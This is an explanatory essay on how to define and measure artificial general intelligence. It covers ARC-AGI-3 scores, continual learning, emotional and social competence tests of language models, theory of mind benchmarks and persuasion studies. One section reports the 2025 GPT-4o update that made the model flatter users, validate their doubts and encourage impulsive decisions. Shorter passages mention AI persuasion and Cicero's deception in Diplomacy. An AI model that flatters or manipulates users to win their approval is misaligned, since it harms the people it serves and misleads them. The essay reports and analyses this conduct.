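| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
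|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When its reasoning was preserved, Astra scored almost the same regardless of how much reasoning it did on each move. Even at maximum effort, it scored about 36 points lower without that preserved reasoning. The difficulty seems to have been keeping track of what it had already worked out.

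Some harnesses raise a model's score without showing much about the model's own ability. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the others. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the score was 0% with or without the harness, so some of the skill had evidently come from the people who built it.

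Preserved reasoning is a different kind of help, because it contains no hints about the games and OpenAI uses it in its ordinary products. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts such general-purpose settings if they are available to all customers and testers report the settings and the cost. The higher score seems fairer for a comparison with people, since the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. It also tests whether a model can write notes good enough for someone else to continue from, which matters at work.

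The gap is smaller for some newer models but larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results that the foundation released on December 4, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores for models up to November 20. *Results* doesn't specify the harness, but its scores for the two OpenAI models and Gemini match the ones with preserved reasoning.

| Model | Standard harness | Score in ARC Prize's list |
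|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in one column and slightly behind it in the other, so which model learns best depends on the column. Good results on older puzzles aren't enough to decide this either. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, where the player sees worked examples of each puzzle, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

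### Learning for an afternoon and remembering for a year

Astra's weights do not change while it plays a game. Anything it learns is in the text and stored reasoning that the harness passes back to it. That material is lost when the session ends unless other software saves it. A person who learns a game on Monday is usually still better at it on Friday, and may be better at similar games too.

In the longer-lasting kind of learning, which researchers call continual learning, a system keeps acquiring skills over months or years without losing the old ones. The obvious method is to train the model again on each new task. But a neural network uses many of the same numbers for different skills, so adjusting them for a new task can damage what it could do before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old material into the new training, but this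 makes each round of training more expensive.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test continual learning. Levels within a game build on each other, but a player needs nothing from one game to solve the next. Chollet's formula also leaves out continual learning, because for simplicity he assumes that a system starts each new task with only its built-in knowledge. He notes that researchers could extend the formula to lifelong learning. Astra's near-perfect score therefore doesn't rule out a weakness like that of GPT-5, which scored zero for storing long-term memories. A mine inspector with that weakness could learn the job very well each morning but would have to learn it again the next day.

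In 2026, much of the work on ARC-AGI-3 went into keeping better records, such as OpenAI's summaries. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition with a system that stores everything a model has seen and done and lets the model search the record with code. In another experiment, Astra could write and run its own programs. For the maze game, it wrote three separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols.

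A saved program is more than a diary entry because it preserves a skill that the model can reuse without retraining. This partly answers the worry that skills are harder to write down than facts, at least for skills that code can express. But Astra built a new set of tools for each game, so the experiment doesn't show that it can accumulate tools over months. A direct test would bring a system back to a game after three months and a hundred other games, and count how many fewer actions it needs than on its first attempt.

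### How much reading is too much

Joscha Bach objects to how much text today's models are trained on and how much computing power they use to answer even the simplest query. He expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person and to learn better from less data. Chen and colleagues had already answered the general objection about data with the example of a chess master who took ten years to become as good as another became in one.

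Their reply is correct about chess. Once both masters play equally well, how long each took to learn doesn't affect the quality of their moves. But if both take up Go, which neither has played, the one who mastered chess in a year will probably do better. If "general" means able to learn, the new game is the case that matters, so the chess example supports a definition based on existing skills better than one based on learning.

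In the comments on Daily Nous, Elisa Freschi objected that the chess comparison also understates the difference in scale, since a small child learns a language from a tiny fraction of the text a model needs. Freschi attributed this to the child recognizing patterns while the model depends on sheer quantity. David Duffy replied that learning from less data doesn't prove that the two processes are fundamentally different.

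Astra's results complicate the dispute, because they show that a model can learn slowly in training and quickly afterwards. Astra needed far more text than any person could read, but then learned unfamiliar games in about half as many moves as successful human players. Chollet's formula doesn't clearly support Bach's position here, because it counts only priors relevant to the task. A system's score on a puzzle game would fall a lot if it had practised on a million puzzle games, but barely if it had read a million recipes.

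The comparison with people also depends on which resource is counted. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, and estimates that electricity equivalent to the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. These figures aren't directly comparable, because most of the players' pay was for their time. Still, Astra was more efficient than people in moves and much less efficient in money and energy. Chollet notes that a definition could also include efficiency in computing, time and energy.

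Bach's standard is also higher than human ability. A system that learned as well as a person from the same amount of reading would not meet it. The standard is a reasonable goal for research, but if people count as general, it is too high to be the minimum for generality.

### An artificial scientist

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett treats intelligence as the ability to adapt, and defines AGI as an artificial scientist. The comparison suits a definition based on learning because scientists work on questions that nobody can answer yet, so the answers are not in any training data. Scientists have to decide what is worth finding out, design an experiment, and change their minds when the result surprises them.

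An ARC-AGI-3 game is a small version of this. The player guesses at a rule, tests the guess with a move and revises it. But the designer has made sure there is a rule to find and a way to win, whereas a chemist may spend years on a question that turns out to have no useful answer. ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require players to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

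The definition is ambiguous about what Bennett's scientist must be able to do. It could require only everyday experiments, such as trying switches to find the one that works the hall light, which almost everyone does. It could also require publishable research, which would exclude most people, including many excellent lawyers and nurses. Current AI systems look strong by the first standard, at least in small artificial worlds. The evidence on the second is mixed. AI has helped to prove famous theorems, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested produced two studies that the original researchers rejected.

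Unlike the definition that requires expertise in every field, Bennett's doesn't require a system to know any law or medicine in advance. A hospital would still want to know how long the artificial scientist would take to become a competent doctor, and whether it would retain its training.

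## Emotional competence

Emotional competence is skill at perceiving, understanding, using and managing emotions, whether or not the person or system feels anything. Bennett's artificial scientist would need it to become a competent doctor, because it would have to notice when a patient is too frightened to take in a diagnosis and decide what to say next. A definition of artificial general intelligence that requires expert-level performance in every field indirectly requires emotional competence, because nobody can be an expert nurse, teacher or mediator without it.

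### The ability model

In 1990 the psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed that some people reason better about emotions than others, and called this ability emotional intelligence. Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (2016), in *The ability model of emotional intelligence*, describe four branches:

- perceiving emotions, which includes telling honest expressions of feeling from dishonest ones
- using emotions to help thinking, for example by choosing a task that suits one's mood
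- understanding emotions, such as how anger may turn into satisfaction, or how somebody will feel next week
- managing emotions in oneself and in other people

Mayer and colleagues regard emotional intelligence as an ability, so they measure it by setting problems and marking the answers. Other psychologists use the term for a set of personality traits, which they measure with questionnaires. Emotion Researcher's *Emotional Intelligence* quotes a typical item: "I am sensitive to the feelings and emotions of others." Anyone, including a chatbot, can agree with that statement. According to Mayer and colleagues, people are poor judges of their own emotional intelligence because their estimates reflect things like self-confidence and wishful thinking. Scores on the ability tests also correlate only weakly with the five main personality traits. The strongest correlation is 0.25, for agreeableness,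 so a kind person may still be bad at reading people.

Skill with emotions also differs from having them. Somebody can feel overwhelming jealousy without recognizing it, and a mediator may understand what everyone in the room feels while staying calm. But the ability model includes identifying one's own emotions, staying open to unpleasant ones and controlling one's reactions. A system that felt nothing could do these things only on behalf of somebody else.

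### Correct answers about emotions

Critics have long doubted that a question about emotions can have a correct answer. *Putting ‘Emotional Intelligences’ in Their Place* lists this doubt as one of two main objections to treating emotional competence as a form of intelligence. The other is that emotions may not be rational processes.

Test designers have tried several ways to decide which answers are correct. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) describe how they changed the scoring of their test, the best-known one. They first argued for accepting whatever most people chose. Later they recommended asking experts separately, so that an answer chosen by 81% of the experts earned 0.81 of a point. For the new edition, eight psychologists used manuals of published research, discussed their disagreements and threw out questions that had no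 clear answer. Other researchers took the answers from a single theory of emotion.

Some of these methods make a test easier for a language model. If the correct answer is the popular one, a model can do well by predicting what people usually say, which is close to what it was trained to do. If the answer comes from a published theory, the model's training data probably includes that theory. The answers may still be right, but a high score is weaker evidence of how the model would handle a situation that no textbook describes.

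### Emotional intelligence as part of general intelligence

In *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*, MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014) analysed the scores of about 700 students on emotional and other mental tests. They concluded that emotional intelligence could be added to CHC theory as a broad ability, with a standing similar to fluid reasoning or visual processing. If they are right, leaving it out of a definition of general intelligence is harder to defend than it would be if emotional intelligence were unrelated to other mental abilities.

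Their result might have depended on the first edition of Mayer's test, which has had many critics. Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren therefore used different tests with 830 people in *A conceptual replication of emotional intelligence as a second-stratum factor of intelligence* (2019). Participants named the emotions in ten photographs of eyes and answered written questions about understanding and managing emotions. They also completed number and letter series and a verbal reasoning test. The emotional tests correlated with each other at 0.50 on average and with the reasoning tests at 0.38. When Evans and colleagues placed emotional intelligence under *g*, it correlated with *g* at 0.70, about as strongly as fluid reasoning did (0.74).

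The replication supports a separate emotional ability that overlaps considerably with the others. However, the figure of 0.70 mostly describes how closely emotional intelligence follows verbal reasoning, because Evans and colleagues had to set one quantity for verbal reasoning to zero to make the model work, which in effect made verbal reasoning identical to *g*. Two of the three emotional tests consist of short written stories, so reading ability could explain some of the link between emotional intelligence and verbal reasoning. A model without *g*, in which the five abilities simply correlate, fitted the scores about equally well.

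Emotional intelligence seems to be part of general intelligence in Spearman's sense, since people who do well on other mental tests tend to do well on emotional ones. That is a reason to include it in any list of abilities based on CHC theory. But these correlations, like those behind the rest of CHC theory, come from people, not machines.

### Knowledge of emotions and skill in living with them

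Another objection is that the tests measure what people know about emotions rather than how well they handle them in practice. *Emotional intelligence and emotion information processing* distinguishes emotion knowledge, which the usual tests measure, from the quick, spontaneous processing of an emotion as it happens. A person may know that a tearful colleague needs attention and still fail to look up from the screen. *The Measurement of Emotional Intelligence* adds that ability tests record people at their best and only weakly predict job performance and job satisfaction.

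Mayer and colleagues accept much of this. They write that people who solve problems intelligently don't always behave intelligently, because motives, self-control and the social setting also affect behavior. Intelligence tests have the same limitation, since many clever people act foolishly. Mayer and colleagues reply that people with higher scores still have better relationships on the whole.

In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, known as EVR, whose case shows that a person can know a great deal and still act unwisely. EVR was an accountant with a family and a good job. At 35, he lost parts of both frontal lobes in an operation for a brain tumour. His IQ remained well above average, and he performed normally on ordinary tests of memory and language. But he put his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. He lost one job after another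 and divorced twice. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing the menus, seating and management of each one.

An accountancy exam wouldn't have revealed the problem, and tests of social knowledge didn't either. When Damasio and Jeffrey Saver later gave EVR written problems about awkward social situations, he did as well as healthy people or better. In one session, after listing plenty of sensible options, he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

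EVR's case shows that a person can know how to act sensibly and still fail to do so, even after decades of sensible behaviour. He was one man with an unusual injury, so his case can't show how often this happens. An examiner who relied on his written answers would have recommended him for a job that he could not have kept. An examiner assessing a language model would not even have a record of decades of sensible behaviour to consider.

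### Language models on emotional intelligence tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five emotional intelligence tests to six AI systems: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each system took every test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The researchers compared the results with those of the people who took the tests during their development, many of whom were students.

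All the questions are in writing. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses which of five emotions, such as hope, regret or relief, Alfonso most likely feels. In another, a colleague who has just lost his job starts to cry ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting.

| Test | Task | AI systems | People | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Name the likely emotion, or its cause | 78% | 60% | 20% |
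| GEMOK-Blends | Name two emotions from a longer story | 85% | 67% | 20% |
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone upset | 78% | 52% | 25% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose two thoughts in response to one's own emotion | 86% | 56% | 50% |
| GECo Management | Choose how to deal with another person's emotion | 75% | 45% | 20% |

The systems averaged 81% and the people 56%. ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 did best, with 84% each, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worst, with 76%. Questions that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the systems, with a correlation of 0.46.

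The average human score of 56% on the Regulation test looks surprisingly low. Choosing one helpful thought and one unhelpful thought earns half a point, so random guessing would average 50%. The instructions probably explain much of this. People had to choose what they *would* think, so someone who admitted a tendency to blame the boss lost marks. On the Management test, they also chose what they would most likely do. An AI system has no such habits to report, and Schlegel and colleagues describe the systems' task as choosing the correct option. These two tests therefore compare the systems' knowledge with something closer to people's usual behaviour.

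On the other three tests, the systems still led by about 21 points on average. Some of that lead depends on which people were tested. When Schlegel and colleagues later gave the original tests to 467 new participants, the human average rose from 56% to 62%. The largest change was on STEM, from 52% to 69%, though the new participants took a shortened version. Memorization may also have helped the systems, since the full question lists for those three tests are online. Memorization is less likely to explain the systems' scores on the Regulation test, where they did best, because its questions are under copyright.

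Even allowing for these problems, the systems showed more knowledge of emotions than most participants. Newer models would probably do at least as well. But the participants were mainly students and online workers, so the study can't show whether any system matches an expert such as an experienced counsellor, which is the comparison Kurzweil's standard requires.

### Tests that a model wrote

Inventing a good question is harder than choosing an answer, so Schlegel and colleagues also asked ChatGPT-4 to write a new version of each test, with answers. It produced 105 scenarios. When 434 people compared these with the originals, they found a close match for only 12%, so ChatGPT-4 had done more than reword what it had seen.

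The 467 new participants took the original and new versions without knowing that a machine had written one of them. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions, which sounds like a near-perfect imitation. But the average hides large errors in both directions:

| Test | Human score on the original | Human score on ChatGPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| STEM (short form) | 69% | 93% |
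| STEU (short form) | 63% | 62% |
| GEMOK-Blends | 68% | 47% |
| GECo Regulation | 54% | 65% |
| GECo Management | 54% | 49% |

A test can't separate people with good emotional understanding from the rest if nearly everybody gets nearly everything right. The new versions also correlated slightly less with other emotional intelligence tests, averaging 0.24 against 0.32 for the originals, although the difference could be due to chance. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-4 is useful for drafting questions but can't replace trials with people. The model seems to handle the subject well but to be poor at predicting what people will find difficult.

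### Faces, voices and long conversations

None of the five tests involved a face or a voice, so they didn't measure the first branch of the ability model. The GECo includes a separate test of recognizing emotions from nonverbal cues, but Schlegel and colleagues didn't use it. The 12 kinds of question in the new edition of Mayer's test include some that use short videos of facial expressions, outline sketches of people's posture, and photographs of a face before and after its expression changes.

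Specialized software can already recognize emotions in video and audio about as well as people can, according to research that Schlegel and colleagues cite. But recognizing sadness in a patient's voice helps a doctor only if the doctor also knows what to say, and an expert has to do both while the patient is still talking.

The written questions also supply all the relevant facts, as most exam questions do. Schlegel and colleagues point out that much of the research uses single requests and that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland. Advice to confront a difficult colleague openly may work in Geneva but do serious harm in another culture. A better test would follow one person through weeks of conversations and check whether the system remembers, for example, that she doesn't want to discuss her father.

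### Empathy and the name on the reply

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what somebody else feels and why, from affective empathy, which is feeling it with them. Schlegel and colleagues take their results as evidence that ChatGPT-4 can do what cognitive empathy requires. They say they didn't address affective empathy, but argue that many uses don't need it, since good advice and attentive replies can help a person feel understood.

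Experiments on how people respond to AI replies partly support this. In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues asked health professionals to compare ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to patients' questions on an internet forum, without telling them who had written each one. The health professionals rated ChatGPT's answers as better and more empathetic. However, ChatGPT's answers were about four times as long, and busy doctors answering strangers for free are not at their most attentive.

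Other researchers have also tested whether it matters who people believe wrote a reply. In a 2024 experiment by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, people who described a difficult situation felt more heard after an AI reply than after a human one, but they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI, whoever had written it. Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2025, after nine studies with more than 6,000 people. An AI wrote all the replies in these studies, but participants found them more empathetic and supportive when told that a human had written them.

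The wording was equally good under both labels, so skill in composing the reply can't explain the difference. But if the task is to comfort someone, the system did worse when its replies were labelled as AI. Whether this counts against the system depends on how a definition describes the task. AI systems already write comforting messages very well, but comforting a person who knows the message comes from an AI is harder, partly because of what that person believes about machines. Those beliefs could change without any improvement in the technology, which is a good reason for a definition of AGI not to depend on them.

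### Pleasing people and helping them

A reply that people rate highly may still be bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the safeguards against flattery. The updated model had done well in automated tests and user trials, though some expert testers had felt it was slightly off.

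Suppose a man writes that he is about to resign because his manager ignored him in a meeting. If the reply flatters him by praising his courage, he feels better and presses thumbs-up. A friend with good judgement might ask what else happened that week, and he might like that question much less.

It is hard to say whether the flattering model lacked emotional intelligence, because the definition has changed. According to Mayer and colleagues, the original model of the 1990s referred to managing emotions to promote people's well-being, while the 2016 version refers only to achieving "a desired outcome". If the desired outcome is a satisfied user, the flattering model succeeds under the newer wording, as would a skilled con artist. The older wording excludes both, but it requires whoever marks the test to decide what is good for someone, and experts will sometimes disagree about that. For a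 doctor or a counsellor, the older wording is closer to what people mean by being good at the job.

The episode also weakens Schlegel and colleagues' suggestion that a system like ChatGPT-4 can reliably perform at its best in every interaction, whereas people's emotional skill varies with mood and tiredness. A change in GPT-4o's training made it worse for all of its users at once, though its knowledge of emotions had probably changed very little. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from its "propensities", or what it tends to do, and want testers to examine both. Emotional intelligence tests for AI have so far mainly measured what systems can do.

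### How two AGI frameworks count emotional skill

Neither the AGI score nor DeepMind's framework has a heading for emotional intelligence, but both include parts of it:

| Skill | AGI score | DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving emotions | Recognizing facial expressions, as part of image recognition | Interpreting faces, tone of voice and body language |
| Using emotions in thinking | Not listed | Not listed |
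| Understanding emotions | Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or know | Theory of mind, with emotions named explicitly |
| Managing emotions | Not listed | Not listed, though cooperation and negotiation require it |
| Expressing emotions | A natural-sounding voice | Varying the rhythm and pitch of speech to express emotions |

*A Definition of AGI* omits emotional intelligence, which is odd because its list of abilities follows CHC theory, and work by MacCann and colleagues supports adding emotional intelligence to that theory as a broad ability. In the AGI score, theory of mind is only one of five parts of reasoning, and GPT-5 lost no points on it. The score also includes psychology as a school subject, with questions such as naming the five main personality traits. A system could therefore reach 100% while giving terrible advice to anyone who was upset. If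 emotional intelligence were added as an eleventh ability with equal weight, a system with full marks on the other ten and none on this one would score about 91%.

DeepMind's framework covers more, since it includes all these skills except speech under social cognition, one of its ten faculties. A serious weakness there would count against a system's generality. Burnell and colleagues also list deception and persuasion as social skills, though they note that these could be harmful. A manipulative system and a considerate one could therefore get the same score on a profile based on this list. That is acceptable in a measure of ability, as long as nobody treats the score as a recommendation.

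### Whether a definition should require feeling

Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how, which rules out requiring it to feel. If two systems would respond identically to every grieving relative, but only one felt anything, no test of their performance could distinguish them. A definition under which only one of them was an AGI would depend on something other than performance.

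People judge each other's emotional competence in much the same way, by performance. A nurse who feels little but always notices who is in distress is better at that part of the job than one who feels deeply but keeps misreading patients. People also judge whether a surgeon explained the risks well without checking what the surgeon felt.

The strongest argument for requiring feeling comes from patients like EVR. Damasio proposed that bodily feelings normally mark some options as bad or promising before a person has thought them through. In experiments by his group, patients with similar injuries could describe disturbing pictures, but their skin showed little of the usual emotional response. Without those signals, EVR could list options indefinitely without choosing one. Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather similarly argue that a doctor's emotional response can draw attention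 to what matters most to a patient.

If these arguments are right, a system without feeling should make worse decisions in messy situations. Long, realistic tests would then expose the weakness, so the definition wouldn't need a separate rule about feeling. EVR's case also doesn't show that every mind needs the mechanism he lost, because a mind built differently might make good decisions without it.

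Another argument is that some human activities consist partly of feeling. An apology without regret is only words, and nobody can mourn with a friend while feeling nothing. Perry argues that empathy means so much because people have limited time and energy and choose to give some of it to someone else. This may well explain why people in the labelling experiments preferred the replies they thought were human. Michael Inzlicht and colleagues see an advantage in AI's lack of these limits, since it can keep offering comfort when a human helper would be exhausted.

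Perry's point is a good reason to want human friends, but it is about the value of a relationship rather than how well someone performs a task, and regret has no experts to compare a system with. A lack of feelings is a problem mainly for definitions as broad as the one Kurzweil gave Science Friday, that a computer with AGI can do "anything a human can do". If mourning is something that humans do, a system without feelings fails that definition whatever its other abilities. Definitions limited to cognitive tasks avoid this problem.

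Parts of the ability model concern a person's own emotions. On the Regulation test, the AI systems scored 86% for choosing helpful thoughts about irritation, though as far as anyone knows they didn't feel any. This shows that they could advise an irritated person, but not that they could control themselves. If a system has no anger to control, lacking that skill doesn't affect its work, just as a person who never gets angry doesn't need to learn to calm down. A hospital needs the system to stay patient and truthful with a man who has been shouting at it for twenty minutes, and testers can check whether it does without knowing what it feels.

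## Social competence

Social competence is skill at understanding other people and at acting well with them. Dealing with a man who is shouting, for example, may require working out why he is angry and persuading him to accept treatment, as well as staying patient. A person can have one skill without the other. A novelist may understand families extremely well but still behave badly with their own.

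In *Intelligence and Its Uses* (1920), the American psychologist Edward Thorndike divided intelligence into three kinds: mechanical for dealing with things, abstract for ideas and symbols, and social for people. Social intelligence included understanding people and being able "to act wisely in human relations." He thought that people who did well at one social task would usually do well at others, so a successful politician could have been a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man. He expected a person's ability to differ much more between the three kinds. The best mechanic in a factory might fail as a foreman for lack of social intelligence.

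Thorndike also saw that social intelligence would be hard to test. He considered showing children photographs and asking which lady was worried, but doubted that pictures could replace reality. He thought that testing most social tasks requires real people to respond to, time to adapt, and the use of face, voice and gesture. He classed the study of general facts about people, as in sociology, under abstract intelligence. Written questions about characters in a story may therefore partly measure abstract intelligence, the kind in which language models are strongest.

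### Theory of mind

Most research on how well AI understands people concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. In the classic test, the false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and somebody moves the marble to a box. A child is then asked where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, and a child who says the box has confused what Sally knows with what the child knows. But a correct answer is weak evidence of theory of mind. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the same answer without any notion of belief.

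Language models could already pass this test in 2024. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with people on five kinds of written test. The models and the people both answered nearly all the false-belief questions correctly. GPT-4 did better than people at recognizing irony, understanding hints and explaining characters' odd behaviour, but worse at recognizing a faux pas.

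In one faux pas story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, without realizing that Jill has just bought them. The GPT models correctly identified the remark as hurtful, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, they usually answered that the story didn't make this clear. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was more likely that she knew or that she didn't, GPT-4 answered correctly every time, so its earlier answers were due to too much caution rather than an inability to work out what she knew. The largest Llama 2 model had scored higher than people on the original faux pas test, but further checks suggested that this was because it tended to answer that characters didn't know things.

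Critics had found that models failed false-belief tests after small changes to the story, such as making the containers transparent. Strachan and colleagues confirmed this for the GPT models, but the 757 people they tested also failed on half of the altered versions. A model's failure on an altered story is therefore weak evidence that it lacks theory of mind unless people do clearly better on the same story.

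### Using knowledge of what someone believes

More recent studies ask whether a model uses what it knows about a person's beliefs. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of AI models and had people check them. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story has three questions:

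- **Belief:** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- **Judgement:** She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would get about 50% right.

| Model | Belief | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
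| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o's 15.3% for judgement is far too low to come from guessing. The model seems to have judged most characters as if they knew what the reader knows. In another story, a woman carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and GPT-4o predicted that her neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Asking it to think step by step didn't help in this case, because its reasoning left out the fact that the neighbour couldn't see the snake.

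The judgement question is a little ambiguous, since buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea if the reader considers everything in the story. But Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three kinds of question more consistently than the models do, so people apparently work out what the questioner means, which is also a social skill.

Reminding a model of its own answer about the character's awareness can greatly improve its scores. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% and its judgement score from 24.9% to 84.1%, but GPT-4o's judgement score still reached only 42.2%. The reminder also tells the model which fact matters, which is help people don't usually get in ordinary life.

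In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three fairly small models with publicly available weights to find out whether models lack the ability or fail to use it. Llama-3.1-8B got 99.4% of the belief questions right but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions. Its behaviour score rose to 63.2% with a reminder, 37.1% with brief training on a related example, and 69.7% with both. Putting a related example in the prompt instead raised the behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered the judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. So some of the failure comes from the model not using an ability it has, though Saxena and colleagues don't claim that this explains all of it.

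The scores depend heavily on the test procedure. Gu and colleagues had scored the same Llama model at 88.1% for belief, 38.5% for behaviour and 54.6% for judgement. Both teams still found a large gap between belief and behaviour. Neither team tested the strongest models of late 2026, for which the gap may be smaller.

### Adapting to a partner

*Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) argues that most tests miss the most important part of theory of mind, which is adapting to a particular partner, because someone reading a story never has to deal with its characters. Testers can usually assume that a person who predicts what somebody will do will also act on the prediction, but they can't assume this about a language model.

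The first experiment used the game rock, paper, scissors. Each model played 100 rounds against an opponent that always made the same move, such as rock. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had acted on those predictions, it would have finished about 95 wins ahead on average, but it finished only about three ahead because it kept choosing all three moves roughly equally often. That is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent but a poor one against an opponent that always plays the same move. A simple program that counted the opponent's moves and experimented a little finished about 92 wins ahead.

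Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The distinction is still useful, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the "knowing-doing gap". It resembles the distinction between understanding people and acting wisely with them. However, Riemer and colleagues measure only whether a player gets good results, and acting wisely can mean giving up a good result, as when an adult lets a child win.

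A newer test by researchers at Google requires cooperation. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, give two copies of a model different professions and the same list of four words. Without communicating, both must choose the same word. For a baker and a firefighter, the words might be *bread*, *hose*, *heat* and *time*. The best choice depends on what each player knows:

- If both know each other's profession, *heat* is the natural choice, because it suits both.
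- If only the baker knows the other's profession, both should choose *hose*. The firefighter has no reason to think of baking, and the baker should realize this.
- If neither knows, both should choose *time*, which has no connection with either profession.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choices nearly 100% of the time in the first two conditions. In the second, most models made them about 20% to 30% of the time, usually because the player who knew more didn't account for what the other didn't know. This was still better than chance, since two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time. In the third condition, almost every model failed unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction.

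The third condition may be unfair, since nobody tells the players how the list was made, and a baker may not see why *time* is more neutral than *heat*. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage in recognizing which words belonged together. A partner that is a copy of the same model is also unusually easy to predict, whereas a newcomer may need weeks to learn real colleagues' habits.

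### Persuasion and negotiation

Moore and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's model o3 could find out what somebody knows and wants, and then use that to persuade them. In the test, a persuader has to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target has its own preferences and knows only some of the facts. It keeps its first choice if the persuader reveals nothing, and switches to another proposal the persuader doesn't want if the persuader reveals everything. To win, the persuader has to reveal only the facts that will lead the target to the intended proposal.

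In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that answered questions honestly, never volunteered information and ignored rhetoric. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded. Revealing facts at random would succeed at most about 10% of the time.

| Persuader | Has to ask what the target knows and wants | Is told at the start |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People | 29% | 22% |

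When o3 had to find things out, it asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. It did very well once it had the information, so it could plan what to reveal but was bad at finding out what it needed to know. People weren't very good at the game either. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that limits on multi-step planning or memory could also explain o3's result, and that the unhelpful target may have put o3 at a particular disadvantage.

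In the second experiment, people played the target's role instead of the program and earned a bonus for choosing well. o3 succeeded 51% of the time even when it had to ask, compared with 34% for human persuaders. It also did better than human persuaders in a third experiment, which measured changes in people's real opinions. A persuader can evidently succeed with people without carefully working out what they believe, either through rhetoric or because people volunteer what they want. An employer who judged o3 only by its results with people would have missed the weakness seen in the first experiment.

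Success in group negotiation can also hide weak social skills. In 2022, Meta announced Cicero, an AI system that played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances through private conversations. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. But *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of further games by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues, concluded that Cicero's main strength was strategy and that people were better than Cicero at persuasion and deception. Cicero was also built for one game, so its success is evidence of high-level performance in a very narrow area.

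### The Turing test

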